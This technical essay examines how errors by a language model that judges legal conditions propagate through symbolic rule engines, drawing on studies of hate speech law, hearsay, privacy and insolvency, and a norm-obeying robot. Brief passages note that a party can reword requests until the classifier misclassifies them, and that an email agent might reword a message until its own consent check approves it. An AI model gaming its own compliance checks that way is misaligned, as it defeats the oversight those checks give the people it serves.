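The system misses about one violation in seven, although the model is wrong about any given condition only one time in twenty. The same arithmetic applies to criminal offences with several required elements. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) lays out one such offence, incitement to hatred in German law, as a logic tree. If the model wrongly marks even one required element as absent, the system clears the post.

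The hotel may have no good reason to think the errors are independent, but it can still work out that recall lies between 0.85 and 0.95. Recall is lowest when the errors never overlap. The model then misreads personal data in 5% of violations, the recipient in another 5% and consent in another 5%, so the system catches 85%. If all the errors fall on the same 5% of violations, the system catches 95%, which is the highest recall possible.

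The lower bound is an instance of a theorem that the logician Ernest Adams made central to his work on probability and that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Suppes first established in 1966. If the uncertainty *U* of a statement is one minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

*U*(conclusion) ≤ *U*(premise 1) + … + *U*(premise *n*)

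Here the sum is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.85. No general theorem could give a better bound, because if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, some pattern of errors lowers the conclusion's probability to exactly that minimum. The rule is also a premise, so if there is a 2% chance that it misstates the hotel's norm for this kind of message, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.83.

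If a model judges each condition of a ten-condition rule correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it judges all ten correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. Ten is a realistic number of conditions. The Dutch insolvency system needed thirteen yes/no answers, though a particular conclusion need not depend on all of them. To catch 95% of violations of a ten-condition rule, a model with independent errors would have to judge each condition correctly about 99.5% of the time.

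Evidence law scholars call a version of this problem the conjunction paradox. If a plaintiff proves breach of duty, causation and damages to a probability of 0.6 each, and the three are independent, the probability of the whole claim is only 0.216. The plaintiff still wins if the jury considers the elements one at a time. Unless its designers use a probabilistic logic, a symbolic engine works like that jury, and a marginal "yes" from the model counts as much as a nearly certain one.

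### Near misses

Recall depends only on how the system handles real violations. Precision also depends on what the lawful messages are like, so it can vary widely even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages (1%) are violations. If errors are independent, the system blocks about 85.7 of these violations. The other 9,900 messages are lawful, so each fails at least one of the rule's three conditions.

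Suppose first that every lawful message fails exactly one. For example, the hotel sends personal data to a third party, but the guest has consented. The system wrongly blocks this message if the model gets consent wrong and the other two conditions right:

0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0451

That makes about 447 false alarms among the 9,900 lawful messages. Precision is 85.7 / (85.7 + 446.7), or about 16%.

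Now suppose that every lawful message fails all three conditions, like a breakfast menu that goes to a guest who asked for it. The system blocks it only if the model makes three mistakes:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

This produces about 1.2 false alarms, and precision is 85.7 / (85.7 + 1.2), or about 98.6%.

| Conditions each lawful message fails | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms in 9,900 | Precision |
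|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.045125 | 447 | 16.1% |
| Two | 0.002375 | 24 | 78.5% |
| Three | 0.000125 | 1 | 98.6% |

The pattern has a simple explanation. To block a real violation, the model must be right about a given condition, which has a probability of 0.95. To block a message that fails that condition, it must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.05. Each failed condition therefore makes a false alarm 19 times less likely. If every lawful message fails *k* conditions, the odds that a blocked message is a real violation are:

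(1/99) × 19ᵏ

This formula does not include the total number of conditions in the rule. A ten-condition rule whose lawful cases all fail on one condition has the same 16% precision as the three-condition rule, but much lower recall.

Real mail is a mixture, and a small share of near misses, lawful messages that fail only one condition, can cause most of the false alarms. If a tenth of the lawful messages are near misses and the rest fail all three conditions, the near misses produce about 45 false alarms and the rest produce one, which makes precision about 65%.

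A hotel's mail may well consist largely of near misses. A booking confirmation is full of personal data, and few guests have formally consented to receive one. The message falls outside the prohibition only because the guest is not a third party. If all lawful messages were like this, perfecting the marks for personal data and consent would leave precision at 16%, because the false alarms come from errors about whether the recipient is a third party. The hotel would do better to compare the recipient's address with the one on the booking. If that comparison gave the wrong answer once in a thousand messages, false alarms would fall from 447 to about nine, and precision would rise to 91%.

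So a single accuracy figure for each condition is of little use in predicting how often the agent will block harmless mail. The hotel needs to know which condition most of its lawful messages fail, and how accurately the model judges that condition in those messages. Assuming a constant 95% accuracy is also optimistic, since a model will probably make more mistakes on borderline messages than on clear cases such as breakfast menus.

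### When errors come together

The 98.6% precision depends heavily on the errors being independent. With independent errors, the model gets all three conditions wrong in one message out of 8,000, but if its errors always coincide, it does so in one out of 20. The system then catches 95 of the 100 violations, slightly more than if the errors were independent, but it also blocks 495 of the 9,900 lawful messages, and precision falls back to 16%.

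A refinement of Adams's theorem, which weights each premise's uncertainty by how much the conclusion depends on that premise, gives the same 5% ceiling on false alarms. When a message fails all three conditions, any one failure is enough to keep the rule from applying, so each premise's uncertainty is multiplied by a third, and the ceiling is 3 × ⅓ × 0.05 = 0.05.

Some evidence, from essay marking rather than guest data, suggests that a model's errors on separate questions are correlated. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on five competencies. After a statistical adjustment for essay quality and model severity, a model's remaining deviations on different competencies still had an average correlation of about 0.26. Educational researchers call this halo, meaning that an overall impression of the essay colours every mark.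 Asking about each competency in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among the six cheapest models. Human markers show halo too, and Sunkavalli leaves open whether models are worse. A hotel could try the same remedy by asking about personal data, the recipient and consent separately, though this would roughly triple the number of calls.

Another obvious remedy is to have several models vote on each condition. If three models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. Unfortunately, different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about how one sentence bears on another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people per question. To estimate how many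 independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, in which *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

On the main dataset *φ* was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the questions right, while its best member got 71.8% and independent voters were predicted to get about 94%. The answer key was a majority view, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, but Kohli found that question difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

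Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model picked the right answer.

This also makes it risky to measure an agent's error rate with another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A hotel that wants to know whether its 95% is accurate needs people to check at least a sample of the marks.

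Errors are not random when the party being judged can choose what the classifier sees. For example, a marketing firm that wants guests' numbers can keep rewording its request until the model misclassifies it as a message from a guest.

### Which way an error points

The harm from a wrong label depends on whether the rule requires the condition to be present or absent. Under a rule against sending personal data without consent, the agent may block a harmless message if the model wrongly labels a file as containing personal data. If the model wrongly labels consent as given, the agent may send a message that it should have blocked.

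When the model is in doubt, a hotel that worries mainly about leaks should therefore have it lean towards "yes" on personal data and third parties, and towards "no" on consent. Telling it to say "yes" whenever it is in doubt would not be cautious, because that would include saying "yes" on consent.

Every "unless" adds a negation, which again reverses the direction of an error's effect. In the spacecraft law, recording a pilot's age as 60 when it is 58 can only help the pilot, since age is an exemption. Recording a suborbital mission as orbital can only hurt the pilot, since it cancels that exemption. A 62-year-old without a licence would then lose the right to fly. Neither mistake affects a pilot with 1,200 hours, because *D* is true and that alone determines the result.

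In rules of this kind, if a condition stands under an even number of negations (including none), a false "yes" can only push the conclusion towards true. If the number is odd, it can only push the conclusion towards false. An engineer can work out the direction for every condition by counting negations before the system runs, without knowing anything about the model.

For some predicates, an error in either direction can cause harm, because different rules use them in opposite ways. Suppose the hotel adds a rule that if a guest has consented to the restaurant next door knowing about her allergies, the agent must tell the restaurant before she dines. The agent discloses medical data without permission if it wrongly concludes that she consented, but if it wrongly concludes that she refused, the kitchen won't know about her nut allergy. The hotel can only decide which mistake is worse, or find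 a more reliable way to record consent.

### One wrong mark, many conclusions

In a larger norm base, the conclusion of one rule is often a condition of the next. The hotel might add two rules about what happens after a forbidden disclosure:

Forbidden(send(*d*, *r*)) ∧ Sent(*d*, *r*) → Breach(*d*, *r*, *p*)

Breach(*d*, *r*, *p*) → Obliged(notify(*p*)) ∧ Obliged(request_deletion(*d*, *r*))

Logicians call the duties in the second rule contrary-to-duty obligations because they arise only when someone has violated another norm. Under the GDPR, for example, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator.

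Suppose another guest did consent, the agent sent his number, and a nightly audit then misreads his form. From that misreading, the engine validly derives that sending the number was forbidden, that a breach occurred, and that both repair duties apply. By morning the agent has told the guest that the hotel leaked his number, and has asked a business partner to delete data it was entitled to receive. If the mistake was instead about whose number was sent, the outcome can be worse, because the apology goes to the wrong guest and reveals that someone else stayed at the hotel, which may be a real breach.

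The opposite error is harder to notice. If the model wrongly classifies the form as giving consent, the agent sends the number. An audit that runs the same form through the same model will probably get the same result, so the engine derives no breach and nobody tells the guest.

A conclusion's reliability depends on how many different marks it uses, not on the length of the chain itself, because the engine adds no errors of its own. If a conclusion needs nine separate marks, each 95% accurate with independent errors, all nine are right about 63% of the time, whether they feed one rule or five. If five rules all use the same mark, that mark counts only once, though a mistake in it affects all five.

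When the rules calculate amounts, a small mistake can also grow. In a US tax example from *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a small language model, Granite 4.1, copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114. The symbolic rules carried this $200 error through the calculation of business income and self-employment tax, and the final result was wrong by $1,956. An ordinary tax rate could not turn $200 into $1,956, so the lower figure presumably crossed some threshold.

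The same model misread the route of an airline passenger flying from Wuhan to Portland as "U.S." instead of "China". The solver then applied domestic fees and calculated a total of $2,249 instead of the correct $2,314. The model made the same mistake with trips involving Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya. Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure, in which a model is reliable for most passengers but repeatedly wrong for those who fly abroad.

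### Right verdicts from wrong marks

A system can reach correct verdicts even when the model has marked the conditions wrongly, so testing only the verdicts can miss these errors. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. During training, the system might learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since the right response to both is to stop. Its decisions would be correct until someone reused it in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

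Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues also give an extreme case, in which a model receives three images of handwritten digits and learns only that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can always satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, define the property these systems lack, symbol correctness. A system has it if the symbols its neural part passes to the solver match a true symbolic description of the input. The paper shows that a system needs this property for people to trust its explanations or reuse its neural part for a new task, and that in general no training method can ensure it.

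The hotel's language model did not learn its concepts from the hotel's verdicts, so this exact shortcut is less likely there. But it could still make a systematic error with the same effect. Suppose it marks a travel insurer as "not a third party" whenever the guest has agreed to sharing, perhaps because the form calls the insurer a partner. The data-sharing rule still gives the right verdict every time, because the guest's agreement is enough to keep the prohibition from applying. Then the hotel adds a rule that the agent must log every disclosure to a third party. The engine applies the new rule correctly to the marks it receives, but the log omits all the disclosures that guests agreed to.

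## Does a logical structure help when a model fills in the conditions?

The 95% accuracy in the hotel's calculations was an assumption, but several research groups have tested hybrid systems on legal cases with known answers. Some also gave a language model the law in plain words and asked it directly for a verdict. Passing the model's answers through a formula often produced better verdicts than asking directly, sometimes by a wide margin, but with some models it made them much worse. Given the relocation argument, it isn't obvious why the formula should help, since the model has to judge the vague terms either way.

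### One trained classifier per condition

Before language models could follow written instructions, a hybrid system needed a separately trained classifier for each condition. In *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) trained such classifiers for Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial.

In their hierarchical model of the law, a state complies with Article 6 only if it passes on all five top-level issues: general fairness, a public hearing, a reasonable length of proceedings, the presumption of innocence, and the minimum rights of the defence. Below these are 18 intermediate factors, such as access to a court, and 34 more specific ones, such as whether the state had legitimate reasons for limiting that access.

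To get training data, the researchers had 27 final-year law students label 695 of the court's judgments over a week of evening sessions. The students agreed moderately well (Fleiss' kappa was about 0.56, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). A pilot had shown that labelling the 34 specific factors was too demanding, so the researchers calculated those labels from the ones a level up. The students read the court's reasoning in each judgment, but the classifiers had to work from the facts section.

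Researchers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into a single score, F1, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On 673 cases, the average F1 was 0.55 for the five issues, 0.37 for the intermediate factors and 0.38 for the specific ones. Accuracy on the two lower levels was about 88%, slightly less than a program would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

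The classifiers also had an easier task than a symbolic engine would require. The students had marked whether each relevant factor was satisfied, but Mumford and colleagues merged the "satisfied" and "not satisfied" labels, so the classifiers only predicted whether a factor was relevant. Those predictions could not decide a case, and the study reports no verdicts. It mainly shows how much work this approach took, with 57 classifiers and hundreds of labelled judgments for one article of one treaty. The classifiers did worst on the factors that rarely came up.

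Some researchers still train classifiers this way. In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues also had a program learn the rules from decided cases instead of taking them from a lawyer. On synthetic cases about compensation for damage and about a welfare benefit, their system's F1 was comparable to that of leading classifiers with no rules to inspect. But a language model had written the case descriptions from the same features that their classifiers had to recover, so the texts were probably tidier than real case files.

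A modern language model can evaluate a new condition from a description, without training for it, so it is practical to test the same logical structure with many models.

### The incitement tree

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* does this for the German offence of incitement to hatred. A person commits the variant in its main example by inciting hatred against a protected target, or by calling for violent or arbitrary measures against it, in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. The logic tree breaks this down into six conditions, its "leaves":

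(IncitesHatred ∨ CallsForMeasures) ∧ SuitedToDisturbPeace ∧ (Group ∨ SectionOfPopulation ∨ Individual)

"Group" means a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, and "Individual" means a person the author attacks for belonging to such a group or to a section of the population. The program works from the leaves up. At least one kind of attack and one kind of target must be present, and the public-peace condition must hold.

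One post in the test data calls for "potatoes", a slang insult for ethnic Germans, to be wiped out. This is a call for violence against a national group. But according to a legal commentary the paper cites, the public-peace condition requires a realistic threat of exclusion, which a majority population does not face. So the post is not punishable under this provision.

Each leaf has its own short guidance text, which experts condense from court decisions and legal commentaries. The language model reads the post together with the guidance for one leaf and answers yes or no. If a court later clarifies what disturbs the public peace, an expert can edit that one text without changing anything else. The tree used in the test is slightly finer than the one above. A legal researcher who did not specialize in this offence built it in about three hours. Refining it on about 50 posts from outside the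 test set took another four or five hours.

The test set began with 1,000 German social media posts. Two paid lay annotators had labelled each post for 15 elements of the offence, and the dataset's creators used a logical formula to derive a verdict from those labels. The main comparison uses the 868 posts on which the two annotators agreed.

Six models judged these posts in three ways: by filling in the leaves of the tree, by answering one long prompt, and by answering a short prompt that asked only whether the post was punishable. The long prompt defined all the elements, explained in words how they fit together, and told the model to go through them one by one. But the model's final verdict did not have to agree with its findings on the elements.

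| Model | Precision, tree | Recall, tree | Precision, long prompt | Recall, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The three best models reached a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 with the tree, compared with 0.34 to 0.49 with the long prompt. The published scores imply that roughly 78 of the 868 posts were punishable. On that estimate, GPT-4o with the long prompt missed one punishable post and wrongly flagged about 150 lawful ones. With the tree, it missed about 12 and wrongly flagged about 13.

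The tree gave a higher F1 than either kind of prompt for five of the six models. If it had only made the models stricter, precision would have risen and recall would have fallen without any improvement in judgment. This fits GPT-5 mini, whose recall fell from 1.00 to 0.14, but not Mistral Large, whose precision and recall both rose.

The long prompt was not reliably better than the short one. Its precision was slightly lower for GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, so giving a model the definitions was not enough to stop it from flagging too much.

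Recall ranged from 0.14 to 0.91 across models given the same tree and guidance. A company that swaps the model behind its norm base may therefore change which cases a norm catches without changing the norm itself.

The size of the improvement is uncertain for several reasons. The labels come mostly from laypeople, not courts. The study excluded 132 posts on which the annotators disagreed, and these probably included many of the indeterminate ones, where the grounding gap matters most. The answer key came from applying a formula to separate elements, which may favour a system that works the same way. The tree also benefited from the 50 pilot posts, and the paper describes no comparable tuning of the long prompt.

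The author, Oskar von Cossel, is affiliated with a Max Planck Institute and with the Rulemapping Group, the company behind the method. The experiments used a proprietary commercial implementation, but he released the label that every configuration gave to each post, so others can recheck the scores.

A legal expert had labelled 102 of the posts and found only nine punishable. On this subset, GPT-4o with the tree caught eight of the nine and raised five false alarms. With the long prompt, it caught all nine but raised 22 false alarms. DeepSeek V3 with the tree also caught all nine, with 12 false alarms, while GPT-5 mini flagged only one post, wrongly. Each punishable post changes recall by 11 percentage points, so these figures can't reliably rank the models. However, the drop in GPT-4o's false alarms from 22 to five is consistent with the larger test.

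### The same definitions without a solver

Unlike the long prompt, the tree gives the model a separate question for each condition and uses a program to combine the answers. In *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) partly tested how much a model gains from the definitions alone, using the hearsay rule in US evidence law. Under this rule, hearsay is a statement made out of court that a party introduces to prove that what the statement asserts is true.

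Their 95 test cases come from LegalBench and are very short. In one example from the paper, the issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked him if he had. The language model first picks out the legal issue *l*, the statement *s* (the nod) and the assertion *a* (that Martin punched James). It then marks which predicates apply, and a solver checks the definition:

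Statement(*s*) ∧ OutOfCourt(*s*) ∧ ∃*a* (Asserts(*s*, *a*) ∧ IntroducedFor(*s*, *l*) ∧ ProvesTruth(*s*, *l*)) → Hearsay(*s*, *l*)

The symbol ∃*a* means "there is some *a* such that". All five predicates apply to the nod, so it is hearsay.

In the simplest version of this system, five of the six models found more of the hearsay than they did with only a few solved examples, but also raised more false alarms. Llama 3.3 found all of the hearsay, but with a precision of 0.48. Sadowski and Chudziak think models tend to look for signs that a predicate applies and neglect signs that it doesn't. They therefore added opposites to the list, such as "in court" beside "out of court", so the model had to choose between them.

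The table shows F1 for the version with opposites, for the few solved examples, and for a version in which the model received the predicate definitions but did everything in one call, without the solver.

| Model | Solved examples | Definitions, one call | Separate steps and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
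| DeepSeek V3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

(The paper prints 0.867 for o3-mini in the last column, but the precision and recall beside it, 0.821 and 0.780, give 0.80.)

The definitions alone raised o1's score by about 12 points, and the separate steps and solver added another nine. The experiment does not show how much of those nine points came from the solver and how much from asking in stages. For the four models that OpenAI had not trained specifically to reason at length, the full method did worse than giving the model a handful of solved examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught every instance of hearsay, but only 54% of what it flagged was hearsay.

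Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that these models could not handle the longer list of predicates. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and computer scientists rather than lawyers had written the definitions. Newer models may also not have this weakness. In *Confidently Wrong*, adding an engine improved the hearsay results of the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the two systems use different rules and prompts, so the different outcome may not be due to the newer model.

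### A small model with a large model's rules

People wrote the logical structure for the incitement and hearsay tests, but in *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote it. GPT-5 turns each provision of a law into a short program that specifies when the provision applies, what counts as complying with it, and any effect it has on other provisions, such as an exception. A verification step scores each draft and GPT-5 revises it, usually for up to ten rounds. A far smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then reads each case and answers the questions needed to run the program.

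Those questions start out general and become specific to the case. The system splits each one into who, what, when and where, following the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who held that a norm is valid for certain people, actions, times and places. In one Korean case, a government agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. A language model that judged the case directly treated the agency's disclosure as sufficient. But Korean law requires people to be able to look up such information at any time, and the question about timing revealed the 16-month gap before publication.

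Kim and colleagues tested the system on cases under the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and Korea's privacy law. The task was to identify which articles someone had violated. The Korean cases come from 406 published decisions by the country's privacy regulator. When Qwen was given the law and the case in a direct prompt, it found most of the violations but also reported a great many that hadn't occurred.

| Law | Recall, direct | F1, direct | Recall, with code | F1, with code |
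|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 96.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 72.8 | 43.5 | 74.7 | 61.2 |
| Korean privacy law | 87.5 | 29.4 | 80.0 | 55.3 |

The paper's main table omits precision, but it can be calculated from the other two scores. On the Korean cases, precision rose from about 18% to about 42%, but more than half of the violations the system reported were still false alarms.

Formal rules alone did not produce this result. Another system in the comparison translated the laws into first-order logic, also with GPT-5 writing the rules and Qwen applying them. On the Korean cases, its F1 was 43.0 and it found only 60.5% of the violations, far fewer than Qwen found without formal rules. When Kim and colleagues removed the case-specific questions from their system, its recall on these cases fell by 37.9 points. So much of the benefit came from the step that connects the rules to the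 facts.

The structure of the code mattered too, but mostly for complicated laws. Removing the template that separates applicability, compliance and effects lowered F1 by 30.9 points on the Korean cases but by only 1.6 on the AI Act, which has far fewer exceptions and cross-references for its length. F1 on the Korean cases was also 16.3 points lower after 14 rounds of revision than after ten, which the researchers attribute to the code becoming overly deductive and drifting away from real situations.

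The advantage is much smaller when the alternative is a strong model. The code raised Qwen's accuracy from 44.6% to 92.0% on a LegalBench task about telemarketing rules, and from 40.3% to 82.7% on one about US tax law. But without any code, GPT-5 scored 90.7% on the telemarketing task and GPT-5 mini scored 81.3% on the tax task. Leads of 1.3 and 1.4 points are too small to mean much when the tax score varied by about three points between runs.

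This still matters to a company that wants to run a small model on its own computers to keep its guests' data on site. But Kim and colleagues tested only small models for filling in the conditions, so we can't tell how much a frontier model would gain from the same structure. The Korean cases may also be easier than the regulator's original decisions. GPT-5 summarized those decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries may have removed distracting or buried facts.

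### Ten insolvency cases

The Dutch insolvency system from October 2026 uses newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5). Boven and colleagues did not ask these models for a verdict without the rules, so we cannot tell from the six or seven correct verdicts out of ten whether the rules helped. The test does give a separate score for each vague term in the law.

Suppose a director sells the company car to himself a few months before the company goes bankrupt, and sets the price off against a loan he says he made to it. An insolvency practitioner can undo the sale if it was voluntary, if it prejudiced the other creditors, and if both sides knew or ought to have known that it would. For certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge unless someone rebuts the presumption.

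The models did well at judging whether an act was voluntary, with precision between 0.78 and 0.88 and recall between 0.88 and 1.00. They found every case of prejudice to creditors, with precision between 0.60 and 0.75. They did poorly on the term "knowledge", and its legal meaning may explain why. Courts ask whether bankruptcy and a shortfall were foreseeable with a reasonable degree of probability at the time, and do not require proof of what the debtor was thinking. Foreseeability depends on facts about the company's finances that a case description may not contain.

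The exact scores for knowledge deserve little weight. Every recall figure is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests only about five of the answers in this category should have been "yes". The category also combines eight different questions, including whether the buyer was an affiliated party and whether someone had rebutted the presumption.

Giving the models earlier judgments to read did not clearly change the number of correct verdicts, but it did change their reasoning. In one case, two models relied on the same precedent for opposite findings about a debtor who had passed a payment on to a third party. Gemini applied the precedent by analogy and found prejudice, because the money was no longer available to creditors. GPT-5.5 distinguished the precedent, treated the payment as correcting a bank's mistake, and found no prejudice, as the court did. The formal rules showed exactly where the models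 disagreed but could not resolve the disagreement.

The result of six or seven out of ten may also understate how well the system would do in everyday work. Most of the test cases come from a law journal that selects cases for their legal interest. Routine cases, in which nobody contests the practitioner's demand, never reach a court and leave no public record, so the researchers had none to test.

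### Why smaller questions can help

A language model asked whether a post is punishable may in effect answer a different question, such as whether the post is offensive. Von Cossel calls this error "scope drift". Offensiveness and illegality are only loosely related. In another German dataset, about nine times as many posts are labelled generally toxic as illegal. In von Cossel's test, most of the direct prompts led models to flag posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes merely for mentioning it. German law punishes Holocaust denial, but under a different subsection from the one in the test.

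With the tree, the model judges each part of the offence separately instead of giving an overall verdict. A general impression that a post is vile can still influence its answers, but the system flags the post only if the model answers "yes" on every required part. One correct "no" on a required part therefore prevents a false alarm, which helps explain why precision improved so much more than recall. This works only if the model is better at judging the parts than the whole.

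Separate questions also stop a model from overlooking a provision because the story is about something else. Kim and colleagues describe a Korean case that reads like an ordinary data breach. When GPT-5 judged the case directly, it found failures in the security measures but missed that the company had no legal basis for processing people's resident registration numbers. Kim and colleagues' system found that violation because it runs the code for every provision, whatever the case seems to be about. In another case, a company appeared to comply because it had obtained consent forms from its employees, but the forms mentioned neither the retention period nor the right to refuse.

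Finally, splitting a norm up can take some questions away from the model altogether, such as the comparison of dates in the Dutch system.

### When the structure makes things worse

GPT-5 mini recognized nearly every punishable post when it gave a single verdict, but hardly any when it filled in the tree. Misses compound, so the model need not have been very bad at judging the individual conditions. If a violation requires three conditions and errors are independent, a model that recognizes each condition in 52% of real violations catches only 14% of them. When a model gives a single verdict, strong evidence for two conditions can outweigh a doubt about the third. The tree prevents this because the model has already turned each doubt into a "no" when the program combines the answers.

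The opposite problem occurs when a model answers "yes" too often. If it marks nearly every condition as present, the formula can filter out very little. DeepSeek V3 still had a precision of only 0.48 in the incitement tree, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged far too much as hearsay.

Von Cossel suggests using the two methods in sequence. A capable model with a short prompt would screen a large number of posts and miss very few violations. The tree would then check only the flagged posts before a human expert sees them. This should save money, but the combination can't catch more violations than the tree alone. With GPT-5 mini in the second stage, that stage would discard about six out of seven real violations found in the first.

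Anyone building such a system should therefore test each condition with the model that will judge it, and test again after changing the model. A good overall result for the tree with GPT-4o is very weak evidence of how it will perform with GPT-5 mini.

A logical structure also helps less when most of the difficulty lies in a single condition. It might well stop the hotel's agent from blocking a booking confirmation just because the message contains a lot of personal data, since the agent would have to decide separately whether the guest is a third party. But in the case of Anna and the travel insurer, the model has to answer the same question about consent with or without the tree.

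## How much compliance is lost to perception alone?

The legal tests compared hybrid systems with models that judged each case directly. Those two approaches differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how many of a hybrid's mistakes came from misjudged conditions. An oracle comparison can measure this by running the same system twice on the same cases, once with the classifier's marks and once with the true facts in their place. The rules and the symbolic engine stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the marks.

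The run with true facts also shows how many violations better grounding would not prevent. Suppose the hotel's agent breaks the data-sharing rule in 10% of test messages, and still breaks it in 4% when a lawyer supplies every mark. A perfect classifier would cut the violation rate by six percentage points, and the remaining four would need a different remedy, perhaps a correction to the rule itself.

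A test of perception is easiest to interpret when the rest of the system is exact. *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a test of a learned planner. Even when given the true state of each problem in symbols, the planner succeeded 35.2% of the time, so perception was far from its only weakness.

### A cube and a forbidden cell

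Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, ran an oracle comparison on a simulated robot that had to obey formal norms. The robot's arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine square cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one. The centre cell, directly between them, is off limits.

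The norms are in defeasible deontic logic, which expresses obligations and permissions and lets one rule override another. Two of the rules are, in slightly simplified notation:

> cube ⇒ Obliged(¬in_cell(4))
>
> sign(green) ⇒ Permitted(in_cell(4))

Cell 4 is the centre, and the second rule overrides the first. Early in each run a sign turns yellow, and the agent must then push the cube into a yellow check-in cell. The sign then turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre and red if it has not. When the sign is red, the arm must stop moving. The cube must stay out of the centre. If it enters anyway, a contrary-to-duty obligation requires it to leave, and the nearest legal cell becomes the agent's new goal.

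The agent receives a camera image and the state of its own arm, but not the cube's position. A learned world model turns the image into a list of numbers and predicts how a given push would change them. A second model, called a probe, estimates the cube's coordinates from that prediction. The planner considers sequences of up to three pushes and discards any push that would leave the cube somewhere illegal by the probe's estimate. It carries out the first push of the plan it selects, then plans again. The simulator changes the sign according to the cube's true position, so a misreading by the probe cannot give the agent a green light.

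Over 400 runs, this agent obeyed the law in 64.7%. The same planner without the law did so in about 11%, so the law had an effect. With true positions from the simulator instead of the probe's readings, the agent obeyed in about 93%. Errors in the probe's readings therefore account for 28.3 points of the 35.3-point shortfall from full compliance, or about four-fifths. The remaining seven points presumably reflect the limits of the planner and the arm.

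The oracle's true positions removed prediction errors as well as perception errors. The agent has to predict where a push will leave the cube and then read the position from its prediction. Waldner and colleagues report only the combined size of the two kinds of error.

That combined error had a median of 1.9 centimetres and a mean of 3.1, but a cube in the exact middle of a cell has only about 2.2 centimetres to spare on each side before its edge crosses the line. One push in ten was off by at least 6.7 centimetres, and one in a hundred by at least 19, which is more than the width of a cell. Errors away from the centre do no harm, but a single bad push towards it is enough to break the law for the whole run.

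The planner's search probably turns more of the model's errors into violations. It looks for pushes that appear legal and bring the cube close to its goal, which is on the far side of the forbidden cell. A push that cuts across the corner of that cell, and looks legal only because the model misclassified it, will often seem the best choice. An email agent that kept rewording a message until its own consent check approved it would have the same problem.

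### Repairing violations that never happened

Misreadings also produced duties that should not have existed. The engine derived a duty to move the cube out of the forbidden cell 129 times. The cube was actually there in 61 of these cases. In the other 68, more than half, the agent set out to repair a violation it had not committed. Compliance figures don't show these errors, because a needless move from one legal cell to another breaks no rule.

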